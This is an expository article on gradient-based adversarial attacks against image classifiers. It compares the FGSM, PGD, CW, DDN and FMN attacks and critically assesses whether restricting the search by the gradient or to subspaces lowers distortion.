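# How gradients are used to narrow the search for adversarial perturbations, and when this helps

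## Adversarial perturbations and the space an attack searches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, which takes an image as a list of pixel values, scores each of a fixed set of classes, and outputs the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for neural networks and framed finding them as a search for the smallest change to an image x that makes the network output a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The change is called the perturbation, δ, and its size is called the distortion.

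The search is hard because the space is so large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, three colour values for each pixel, and an attacker may raise or lower every one of them. Most attacks guide the search with the input gradient, g, which is the derivative of a loss (a number that measures how far the model is from some answer) with respect to each entry of the input. Many attacks also use gradients to narrow the search to a few pixels, a few directions, or perturbations shaped like the gradient. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-Based Adversarial Attack*, claimed that such a constraint can raise the success rate and lower the distortion at once. This is possible because an attack may not find the best perturbation that exists. Narrowing the search cannot improve that best perturbation, but it can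 help the attack find a better one than it otherwise would.

### Norms, goals and access

Attack papers measure distortion with one of three norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that change, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. A perturbation can be small under one norm and large under another. With pixel values between 0 and 1, switching one entry from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 under all three. Adding 0.01 to every entry of the 224-by-224 image gives an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.01, an ℓ2 distortion of about 3.9 and an ℓ0 distortion of 150,528. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no norm matches human perception perfectly and decline to say which is best. Comparing two attacks makes sense only under the same norm. Even ℓ0 distortions may not be comparable, because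 Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, while some other work counts each value separately.

A targeted attack aims for a wrong class chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest targeted perturbation across all wrong classes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.94 to reach whichever wrong digit was easiest, 3.47 for a randomly chosen one and 6.03 for the hardest.

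The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that attacking a ResNet network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, can take as few as ten gradient computations with white-box access. Black-box attacks of that time needed on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 queries. Black-box attackers can build a perturbation on a surrogate, a model of their own that resembles the target, and hope that it also works on the target. They can also estimate the gradient from how the target's scores respond to small changes in the input. If the target returns only labels, they have to work from those, which is harder.

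### Three attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Near x, a small perturbation changes the loss by roughly g·δ, the sum over all entries of gᵢδᵢ. If no entry may change by more than ε, the way to make that sum as large as possible is to move every entry by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the target class and subtracts the step to reduce that loss (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The predicted change in the loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, which grows with the number of entries. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason adversarial examples exist, since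 thousands of changes, each too small to notice, all move the loss in the same direction. A single step was often enough to make the models of 2014 misclassify an input. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, which is deeper.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by fixing a set S of permitted perturbations, for instance all those with ℓ∞ distortion up to ε. Each iteration computes the gradient at the current point, takes a small step of size α, and projects the result back into the permitted region around x:

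xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection Π clips each entry to within ε of its original value. Since the loss of a neural network has many local maxima, attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starts on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes). The end points were far apart, at nearly right angles to one another, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This suggests that, on those networks, another gradient method would find little that a full-space PGD search with enough steps had missed, though isolated maxima that gradients rarely lead to could still exist.

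PGD fixes the distortion and looks for the worst error within it. The CW attack of Carlini and Wagner also tries to make the distortion as small as it can. In its ℓ2 version it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i (its logit), t is the target class and κ is a confidence setting. With κ = 0, f is positive as long as some other class outscores the target and zero once the target leads; a larger κ demands a wider lead. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, the distortion term dominates and δ never gets across the boundary between classes. If it is too large, the first steps rush to reduce f with no regard for distortion, and the search settles somewhere poor. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but at a growing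 cost in distortion.

So the attacker has to search for the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 iterations in each, or 200,000 iterations per image. Zhang and colleagues give this amount of computation as a reason to narrow the search. The CW attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by optimising a new variable u in place of δ, where xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh uᵢ + 1).

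The iterations use Adam, a common optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of each variable's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that variables with large and small gradients move at a similar pace. Carlini and Wagner found equally good perturbations with plain gradient descent, but it took much longer. Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, so there is usually little room for improvement after 10,000. An attack that stops after 100 iterations may leave more.

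### Four kinds of restriction

The limit ε in PGD bounds the size of the perturbation but allows every direction. A restriction rules out some directions or makes them slow to reach. Attackers restrict the search in at least four ways, and use the gradient differently in each.

One way to narrow the search is to choose a subspace V without using the gradient, then project the gradient onto V at every step. V consists of all the combinations of some chosen set of directions. Guo and colleagues use the smooth patterns in an image. They convert the gradient into wave components with the discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG compression), drop the high frequencies and continue with what remains. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, use randomly drawn subspaces instead. They write δ = Uz, where the columns of U are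 perpendicular unit vectors that span V, and run PGD on z, which has fewer entries than δ.

When an attacker chooses which input entries to change, the gradient determines which ones remain available to the search. As Carlini and Wagner summarise it, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues uses derivatives to estimate how changing each pair of pixels would affect the target's score and the sum of all the other scores. Among the pairs that would raise the first and lower the second, it changes the one for which the product of the two effects is largest in magnitude. It repeats this until the classification flips or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and repeatedly freezes those with little effect on the output. Any given selection of pixels limits the search to a subspace, but the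 number of possible selections is enormous, so how much the attacker loses depends on how good the selection is.

Zhang and colleagues restrict the search by a change of variables. They set

δᵢ = −θᵢ · gᵢ / ‖g‖₂

with g the gradient of the CW attack's f, and let Adam adjust θ instead of δ. Strictly speaking this shuts out almost nothing. Wherever gᵢ is not zero, some value of θᵢ (negative if need be) gives any δᵢ one likes. What changes is the pace. Adam moves all the θᵢ by similar amounts, so a pixel with a large gradient travels far in one iteration and a pixel with a tiny gradient hardly stirs. In a run of a few dozen iterations the small-gradient pixels are out of reach for practical purposes; in a run of many thousands they need not be. This restriction therefore gets its force from the limit on iterations.

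The remaining approach is used in black-box attacks, where the attacker has no access to the target's gradient. The attacker uses the gradients of surrogate models as candidate directions and queries the target only to find out how far to move along them. *Subspace Attack* (2019) does this with a small number of surrogates, and gets a range of somewhat different gradients from each one by randomly switching off parts of it (dropout). The paper attributes most of the attack's failures to imperfect alignment, meaning that too little of the target's true gradient lay within the span of the surrogate gradients. Adding random directions to the set did not help much.

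### What a restriction can improve

Restricting the search to a subset V of the space cannot reveal a smaller adversarial perturbation of x than the smallest one overall, because every perturbation in V is also in the full space. This holds for every norm, model and choice of V. For the same reason, the restriction cannot raise the best achievable success rate at a given size limit ε, since if V contains an adversarial perturbation of size ε or less, so does the full space. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines adversarial perturbations within V and treats the ordinary adversarial perturbation as the special case in which V is the whole space.

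It says nothing about what a search will find. Write d\* for the least distortion in the full space and d\*ᵥ for the least distortion within V, and let d and dᵥ be the distortions that an attack with a given search budget reaches in each. Then

dᵥ − d = (d\*ᵥ − d\*) − [ (d − d\*) − (dᵥ − d\*ᵥ) ]

The first bracket is the increase in the minimum distortion caused by the restriction, which is never negative. The second is the amount by which the full-space search overshoots its own optimum, minus the amount by which the restricted search overshoots its own. Narrowing lowers the distortion only when the second bracket is larger than the first. If the full-space attack already gets close to d\*, narrowing can lower the distortion only slightly, if at all.

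Full-space attacks miss some adversarial perturbations for ordinary reasons. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, noted that finding the closest adversarial image exactly is hard in general, and that their method would be exact only for a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard PGD step sizes were too small for δ to reach the distortion limit ε, so the attack's effective limit was much smaller than the stated one. When a restricted search beats a full-space attack with problems like these, the reason may be the weak baseline rather than the restriction.

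Mean distortion can also be misleading when an attack fails on some images, because papers commonly average over only the successes, which tend to be the easy images. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests against the hardest target class, a version of f based on the network's output probabilities had a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.93, less than half the 6.03 of the version based on raw scores. But it succeeded on only 18% of the images, while the raw-score version succeeded on all of them. Lower mean distortion is weak evidence of a better attack if the success rate is also lower. It is much better evidence if the success rate is higher, because the harder images that the attack adds would normally raise the mean.

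### The price in a linear model

For a linear classifier one can calculate the price exactly. Let m be the margin, the correct class's score minus that of its rival, and let w be the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. In a linear model w is the same everywhere, so a perturbation δ changes the margin to m + w·δ, and the attack reaches the boundary when w·δ = −m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. Hence ‖δ‖ ≥ m/‖w‖, and the perturbation

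δ = −(m/‖w‖²) w

attains that bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the same result in geometric form: the least ℓ2 distortion is the distance from x to the boundary, and the best direction is perpendicular to it.

If δ must lie in a subspace V, the component of w perpendicular to V contributes nothing to w·δ. The same steps then apply with the projection Π_V w in place of w, and the least distortion becomes m/‖Π_V w‖, as Fawzi and colleagues also find. The restriction multiplies the least distortion by ‖w‖/‖Π_V w‖, which is one divided by the alignment of the gradient with V. An alignment of 0.5 doubles the least distortion, and at an alignment of 0 no perturbation in V works, however large. The number of dimensions in V matters only through its effect on alignment, so restricting δ to a single direction does not increase the least distortion if that direction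 is w.

Take an image of two pixels with w = (3, 4) and m = 5, so that ‖w‖ = 5.

| Pixels that may change | Alignment | Best δ under ℓ2 | Least ℓ2 distortion | Least ℓ∞ distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Second only | 0.8 | (0, −1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First only | 0.6 | (−1.67, 0) | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Keeping only the pixel with the larger gradient raises the least ℓ2 distortion by 25%, and keeping only the other raises it by 67%. The last column uses the general rule that the least ℓp distortion is m/‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞, that means dividing m by the sum of the absolute entries of w, here 7. Godfrey and colleagues prove the version for subspaces, which for a set of pixels leaves the other pixels' entries out of ‖w‖_q. How much a restriction raises the least distortion depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, giving up the first pixel raises it by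 75%, because the best perturbation moves both pixels by the full amount. Under ℓ0, giving up that pixel doesn't raise it, because changing one pixel was always enough.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin and its own w, so the attacker computes the distance for each and takes the smallest. The nearest rival isn't necessarily the one with the second-highest score, and it can change when the attacker restricts the search from the full space to V.

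Deep networks are not linear, so w changes as the input moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore apply the formula repeatedly. They treat the network as linear at the current point, step to where the boundary would then be, and recompute the gradient, repeating this until the class changes. A subspace built once from the gradient at x is not updated in this way, so its alignment starts at 1 but may fall as the input moves. Mądry and colleagues found that some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, meaning they pointed partly against it. They also found that the overall correlation with the gradient weakened as the permitted distortion grew.

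## Scaling the CW attack's perturbation by the gradient

In a linear model, the smallest adversarial perturbation in ℓ2 norm points along the gradient. The CW attack eventually finds this direction, but with Adam as its optimiser it starts in a different one. In December 2018, Zhang and colleagues proposed building the gradient into the perturbation from the first iteration. They reported far less distortion than their version of the CW attack produced in a similar number of iterations, and attributed the improvement to a smaller search space. The improvement is large, but the explanation is much less convincing, because their change of variables removes almost no perturbations from the search.

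### How the attack works

The attack keeps the CW attack's loss, sets δᵢ = −θᵢ · gᵢ / ‖g‖₂, and adjusts θ with Adam. Every θᵢ starts at θ₀ and g/‖g‖₂ has length 1, so the first perturbation is a step of ℓ2 length θ₀ directly down the gradient. Without the normalisation, the length of that step would depend on how steep f is at the image.

Zhang and colleagues took the idea from the fast gradient sign method. They object that this method changes every pixel by the same amount, which people notice most easily in smooth areas such as a plain background, so they give each pixel its own θᵢ. They concede that δ no longer strictly follows the gradient once the θᵢ differ, and rely on their experiments to show that their method works anyway.

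In the pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues give, the attack is a short loop:

1. Compute g at the current image and set every θᵢ to θ₀.
2. Form a new image by subtracting θ · g/‖g‖₂, entry by entry, from the current one.
3. Compute the loss at the new image, measuring distortion from the original x, and update θ to reduce it.
4. Stop if the network now outputs the target class or the number of passes has reached a set limit. Otherwise go back to step 1.

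Read literally, the loop updates θ once and then discards the update, because the next pass resets θ. Step 3 must therefore stand for a whole run of Adam iterations. If so, g stays fixed during each run, and the attack recomputes it only when a run ends without reaching the target class. Zhang and colleagues say they included the extra passes for high-confidence examples, which need larger perturbations. At confidence 0 (κ = 0 in the CW loss), most images probably needed only one g, computed at the original image.

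Even with g fixed, the attack responds to changes in the network's gradient as the image changes, because every iteration updates θ using the gradient of the loss at the current image. This gradient determines which way each pixel moves, and g sets how far it moves relative to the others.

### The two-dimensional example

To illustrate the smaller search space, Zhang and colleagues generated two classes of points in the plane, with 1,000 training points and 200 test points in each. The ideal boundary between them is the line x₁ + x₂ = 10. They trained a small neural network that classified every point correctly, then picked one point at random and ran both the CW attack and their own on it. Their attack moved along the gradient, straight towards the boundary. The CW attack took a different route at first, but its last few steps nearly coincided with those of their attack. They concluded that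 the restriction had shrunk the search space without excluding the perturbation the CW attack was looking for.

They call the example too simple to stand for image recognition. It also has two more specific problems. First, θ has two entries, so the attack can reach every point of the plane as long as neither entry of g is zero. It followed a line because of how Adam moved θ. Second, the two entries of the ideal gradient are equal at the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 10, so an attack that moves both coordinates by the same amount also heads straight for the boundary. The CW attack's early detour must have had some other cause, perhaps its tanh variable or an imperfectly learned boundary. A boundary at another angle would have been a better test of whether weighting the coordinates by their gradients helps.

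### The reported gains

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images to attack a network with Carlini and Wagner's architecture that classified 76.7% of test images correctly. For ImageNet, they attacked a pre-trained Inception v3 network using 500 validation images, each from a different class. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Besides the CW attack, they tested Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack and an ℓ2 version of I-FGSM, the iterated fast gradient sign method.

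These are the results at confidence 0. Every attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 mean ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 iterations | ImageNet success | ImageNet mean ℓ2 | ImageNet iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-scaled CW | 0.856 | 28 | 100% | 1.083 | 52 |
| CW1 | 3.220 | 27 | 99.6% | 4.978 | 36 |
| CW3 | 2.459 | 109 | 100% | 3.030 | 116 |
| CW6 | 1.876 | 197 | 100% | 1.813 | 216 |
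| CW10 | – | – | 100% | 1.497 | 312 |
| L-BFGS2 | 0.941 | – | 95.8% | 2.000 | – |
| I-FGSM | 1.409 | – | 100% | 1.625 | – |

Zhang and colleagues do not define the numbers in the names CW1, CW3, CW6 and CW10. Each is most likely the number of values of c that the attack tried per image. The setup allows up to 100 iterations for each value of c, and the average total number of iterations rises roughly in proportion to the number in the name, at 27 to 39 times that number. The gradient-scaled attack appears in the original tables as "Our1", so it presumably used a single value of c.

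The claim of a higher success rate than the CW attack rests on two of the 500 ImageNet images. CW1 failed on those two, and CW3, CW6 and CW10 failed on none. If CW1 and another attack were equally reliable, and exactly one of them failed on each of two images, both failures would be CW1's a quarter of the time by chance. L-BFGS, which had no gradient scaling, failed on 21 ImageNet images, but on CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time with only 10% more distortion than the gradient-scaled attack. It may have needed more computation, because each L-BFGS iteration contains a line search, and Zhang and colleagues give no iteration counts for it. The I-FGSM figures are harder to interpret because they raised the size limit ε until the attack succeeded on all the images, so the hardest image set the limit for the rest.

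The distortion results are much stronger, though the advantage shrinks as the CW attack is given more search iterations. On ImageNet, CW1 produced 4.6 times as much distortion as the gradient-scaled attack, CW3 2.8 times, CW6 1.7 times and CW10 1.4 times. On CIFAR-10, the ratio fell from 3.8 for CW1 to 2.2 for CW6. The gradient-scaled attack produced far less distortion for the same amount of computation, and CW10 still produced more with six times as many iterations. But a good enough search of the full space must be able to close the gap.

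Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks at higher confidence settings, and the results show how far the CW runs were from their optimum. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-scaled attack had a mean distortion of 1.547 at a confidence of 25, which requires the new class to lead by a wide margin. CW6 used more distortion on the same images, 1.876, at confidence 0, where it only had to change the class. When CW6 also had to reach a confidence of 25, its distortion rose only to 2.096, and the ratio of its distortion to the gradient-scaled attack's fell from 2.2 at confidence 0 to 1.4.

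The limit of 100 iterations can't be the whole reason. Both attacks ended a run when it stopped making progress, and on CIFAR-10 CW1 stopped after 27 iterations on average, at a distortion of 3.220. This suggests unsuitable settings, such as a learning rate too large for the search to converge, at least as much as too few iterations.

### Why the scaling helps Adam

Zhang and colleagues do not analyse how their change of variables affects Adam, and the calculation below is not from their paper. It assumes a linear model, in which f(x + δ) = m + g·δ until the target class has the highest score. Here m is the initial gap between the highest score and the target's.

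When Adam adjusts δ itself, the derivative of the loss for pixel i is 2δᵢ + c·gᵢ. At δ = 0 this is c·gᵢ, and on the first iteration Adam divides it by its own magnitude. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the learning rate, just as in the fast gradient sign method. When Adam adjusts θ instead, and all the θᵢ share a value θ, the derivative for pixel i is

−(gᵢ² / ‖g‖₂) · (c − 2θ / ‖g‖₂)

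The second factor is the same for every pixel, and Adam's division cancels the first. All the θᵢ therefore move by the same amount. Since they started equal, they stay equal, and δ never leaves the gradient's line. (This ignores the tiny constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Plain gradient descent on δ, with no change of variables, would also stay on that line because both parts of the derivative lie along it. Adam discards the proportions of the gradient to move faster, and the factor gᵢ restores them. The scaling makes sense only with this kind of optimiser. Under plain gradient descent on θ, the first step would change δᵢ in proportion to gᵢ³, which gives far too much weight to the pixels with the largest gradients.

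Suppose f must fall by m = 18, and take ten pixels, one with a gradient of 9 and nine with a gradient of 1. If every pixel moves by the same amount s, f falls by 18s, so s must be 1 and the ℓ2 distortion is √10, or about 3.16. Moving along the gradient requires a distortion of only 18/√90, or about 1.90. Both perturbations lie in the same ten-dimensional space, and either variable can express them.

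How much the equal steps matter depends on c. At c = 0.4, the smallest value that works in this example, the derivative for a small-gradient pixel changes sign once the pixel has moved by 0.2, so those nine pixels settle there while the tenth continues to 1.8. The result is the ideal perturbation, with a distortion of 1.90. At c = 4, the small-gradient pixels would not turn back until they had moved by 2, but the attack crosses the boundary when all ten pixels have moved by about 1, at a distortion close to 3.16. A long run can gradually reduce the excess distortion, but a short run may end first. With θ as the variable, the attack crosses the boundary at a distortion of 1.90 for every c above 0.4, overshooting by at most one step.

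So the scaling is partly a substitute for tuning c, which would explain why the gradient-scaled attack did well with what was probably a single value. It is hard to find one value that suits the ordinary CW attack. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) ran that attack on MNIST with nine search steps and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000. A c large enough for the hardest images is far too large for most of the others, and trying more values reduces the distortion, as it did from CW1 to CW10.

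The scaling also changes the length of a step. If Adam moves n entries by η each, the step has an ℓ2 length of η√n. Inception v3 takes 299 by 299 pixel images, which have 268,203 entries, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a first step of length 5.2. The CW attack's tanh variable reduces this by at least half, but 2.6 is still more than twice the gradient-scaled attack's final distortion. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 entries, the same learning rate gives at most 0.28. In the gradient-scaled attack, moving every θᵢ by 0.01 lengthens the perturbation by exactly 0.01, whatever the image size. Lowering the ordinary CW attack's learning rate for larger images could have a similar effect, though pixels with small gradients would still move too far at first.

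Direction alone probably doesn't account for the factor of 4.6 on ImageNet. In a linear model, equal steps require √n·‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁ times as much distortion as steps in the gradient direction, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. This ratio is 1.67 in the ten-pixel example, and about 1.25 for a large image whose gradient entries follow a normal distribution. For the ratio to reach 4.6, the gradient would have to be as uneven as one with 5% of its entries equally large and the rest zero. Much of the difference more plausibly comes from overshooting, caused by an unsuitable c or learning rate.

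### How the results compare with better-tuned attacks

Carlini and Wagner had already attacked the same two kinds of network with a far larger budget. For randomly chosen target classes, they reported a mean ℓ2 distortion of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet, with 100% success on both. The gradient-scaled attack's distortion is 1.083 on ImageNet, about 13% higher than theirs, and 0.856 on CIFAR-10, 2.6 times theirs.

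Rony and colleagues ran the missing comparison, using a CW attack tuned for only 100 iterations. They fixed c for each dataset, trying five learning rates and seven values of c and keeping the pair with the lowest median distortion. Zhang and colleagues had tuned their baselines mainly to reach a high success rate within few iterations, which favours large steps and a large c. The table gives mean distortions for targeted attacks, averaged over successes, and includes DDN, the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed.

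| Attack | Results from | Most iterations per image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW1 | Zhang and colleagues | 100 (probably) | 3.220 | 4.978 (99.6% success) |
| Gradient-scaled CW | Zhang and colleagues | 100 (probably) | 0.856 | 1.083 |
| CW, tuned, one c | Rony and colleagues | 100 | 0.310 (99.3% success) | 1.772 (96.7% success) |
| DDN | Rony and colleagues | 100 | 0.293 | 1.026 (99.98% success) |
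| DDN | Rony and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.287 | 0.844 |
| CW | Rony and colleagues | 90,000 | 0.280 | – |
| CW | Carlini and Wagner | 200,000 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

The three sets of results are not strictly comparable. The CIFAR-10 networks share an architecture, but each group trained its own, with accuracies of 76.7%, 80% and 85.5%. On ImageNet, all three groups used a pre-trained Inception v3 but chose different images, and Zhang and colleagues used the fewest. The other two groups measure distortion with pixel values between 0 and 1, while Zhang and colleagues do not state their scale. If they used −1 to 1, as some image models do, all their distances should be halved. The gradient-scaled attack's distance on ImageNet would then be 0.54, well below what DDN achieved with 1,000 iterations, so that scale seems unlikely for their ImageNet results.

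None of this explains the tenfold difference on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues' CW1 had a distortion of 3.220 and the tuned CW attack had 0.310 with a similar limit on iterations. Even half of CW1's distortion would be about five times that of the tuned attack. The CW attack could evidently do much better in 100 iterations than CW1 did. The tuned version also had less distortion than the gradient-scaled attack, so the reported gain on CIFAR-10 mostly reflects a weak baseline.

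The evidence for the method is stronger on ImageNet, where the gradient-scaled attack succeeded on all 500 images with a distortion of 1.083. The tuned CW attack had a distortion of 1.772 and failed on 3.3% of its attempts. The length of Adam's steps could explain why the two datasets differ. An Inception image has 87 times as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image, which makes Adam's first step about nine times as long at the same learning rate. The lowest learning rate Rony and colleagues tried was 0.01, and even that may have been too high for the larger images. Zhang and colleagues did not test a CW attack with gradient-proportional steps and no θ, which would have shown whether the change of variables itself contributes anything.

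### Efficient search without the scaling

DDN takes such steps. Its name stands for "decoupled direction and norm", and it appeared a month before the gradient-scaled attack. It has no c. It keeps a current perturbation δ and a separate target length ε, which starts at 1, and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at the current image, scale it to unit length, and move δ by a step of size α along it, in the direction that favours misclassification.
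2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image is already adversarial, and by 1.05 if it is not.
3. Rescale δ to length ε and clip the pixels to the permitted range.

DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Once the best direction has stabilised, the image crosses back and forth over the boundary, and each pair of crossings multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, which slowly reduces the perturbation's length. Like the gradient-scaled attack in a linear model, DDN takes steps that preserve the proportions of the gradient and have the same length for any number of pixels. But DDN computes a new gradient at every iteration, and δ may take any direction.

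In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, DDN with 100 iterations had a mean distortion of 0.383 and a success rate of 99.6%. The CW attack, with nine values of c and up to 10,000 iterations for each, had a mean distortion of 0.469. For 1,000 images, DDN took less than ten minutes and the CW attack more than 35 hours. The CW attack in the full space was therefore still well short of the optimum after tens of thousands of iterations, and DDN closed at least part of the gap by searching the same space better. On the smaller datasets, DDN had less room to improve on the long CW runs, which slightly beat it on MNIST and in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

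Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the approach to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Their attack, FMN, also steps along the normalised gradient and adjusts ε separately. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets ε to the current distortion plus L/‖∇L‖_q, a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, where L is the margin. After that, it shrinks or enlarges ε by a percentage that falls over the run. FMN treats ε as an upper limit, whereas DDN always rescales δ to length ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that this forced rescaling hinders exploration, especially under norms that favour changing few pixels. In *HO-FMN* (2024), a study of how to tune the attack, FMN starts with no limit on ε, so that its early iterations are unconstrained. Zhang and colleagues' method, by contrast, shapes the perturbation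 most strongly at the start.

Pintor and colleagues compared speeds by counting the queries (forward passes through the network) that each attack needed to come within 10% of the ℓ2 distortion it had reached after 1,000. Across three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, and both targeted and untargeted attacks, the CW attack needed 33 to 144 queries, DDN 4 to 20 and FMN 7 to 29. These counts measure how quickly each attack approached its own final distortion, not how small that distortion was. When Pintor and colleagues chose the best settings for each image separately, the targeted CW attack matched DDN. On one network, for example, its median distortion was 1.27, against 1.29 for DDN and 1.21 for FMN. With one group of settings for all images, the medians on that network were 2.90, 1.31 and 1.28. The CW attack could find good perturbations, but it needed settings fitted to the image.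 Scaling by the gradient reduces this weakness in the linear model, and DDN and FMN reduce it without fixing the proportions of δ in advance.

The broadest comparison is *AttackBench*, in which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. They ran every attack untargeted and allowed it 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, enough for about 1,000 ordinary iterations. They scored each attack by comparing its distortions with the smallest that any attack had found for each image, so 100% means it always matched the best known result. Under ℓ2, DDN ranked first on both datasets, with 92.9% on CIFAR-10. FMN was in the top five on both, unlike the CW attack, which they had cut down to fit the budget. Some of the benchmark's designers had also designed DDN or FMN, but they used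 default settings throughout and published their code.

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or apply a linear projection to it, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Most also reduce the step size during the run, and only a few use Adam or momentum. Cinà and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell from their ranking how much each contributes. The ranking does show that an attack can come close to the best known ℓ2 distortions in about 1,000 iterations without tying δ to a stored gradient.

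The benchmark also shows how much a baseline's score can depend on its implementation. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, a version of PGD that adapts its own step size scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in its designers' original code, which used a different loss. Zhang and colleagues took their baselines from CleverHans, one of the libraries whose implementations were less often among the best in the benchmark, though Cinà and colleagues tested versions several years newer. The benchmark did not include the gradient-scaled attack.

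## Random subspaces and subspaces built from gradients

Unlike scaling δ by the gradient, confining it to a subspace V rules out most perturbations no matter how many iterations the attack runs. In a linear model, this increases the minimum ℓ2 distortion by a factor of one over the alignment of the gradient with V, so the increase depends on how the attacker chooses V. The simplest way is to draw V at random. A more careful attacker collects gradients from many images and builds V from the directions they share.

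With white-box access, neither kind of subspace reduces the computation needed for a gradient, and in a linear model, restricting the attack to a random subspace can only weaken it. It is still useful to know by how much, because some attackers control only part of the input, such as one sensor out of several, and black-box attackers often accept extra distortion in return for fewer queries.

### PGD in random subspaces

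Godfrey and colleagues tested attacks restricted to random subspaces on three image classifiers: a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They drew a new subspace for every image, ran 16 steps of PGD inside it, and recorded the share of images that the network misclassified. On ImageNet they used 10,000 validation images and tried eight subspace sizes with eight values of the distortion limit ε. They chose steps long enough for δ to reach that limit.

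Most of their subspaces were random sets of input entries. For example, the attacker could change only a random 10% of an image's colour values. They tested subspaces pointing in uniformly random directions only on MNIST with an ℓ2 limit, where the results were similar. Their success rate also includes images the network misclassified before any attack. For the ResNet-50, these are about 27% of images, so its success curves start at about 27%.

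The success rate fell as V shrank, but it fell markedly only when V had less than about 10% of the dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues then found that one quantity accounted for nearly all the variation in success, whatever the combination of ε and subspace size:

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here X is the full input space and p is the norm that limits the distortion. The exponent is 1 for ℓ∞, where q = 1, and ½ for ℓ2, where q = 2. Plotted against this quantity, the success curves for different subspace sizes nearly coincided. An attack restricted to 10% of the dimensions therefore needs about 10 times the ℓ∞ limit, or √10 ≈ 3.2 times the ℓ2 limit, to match the success of a full-space attack. At a fixed ε, the quantity grows with dim V, so shrinking a random subspace never helped.

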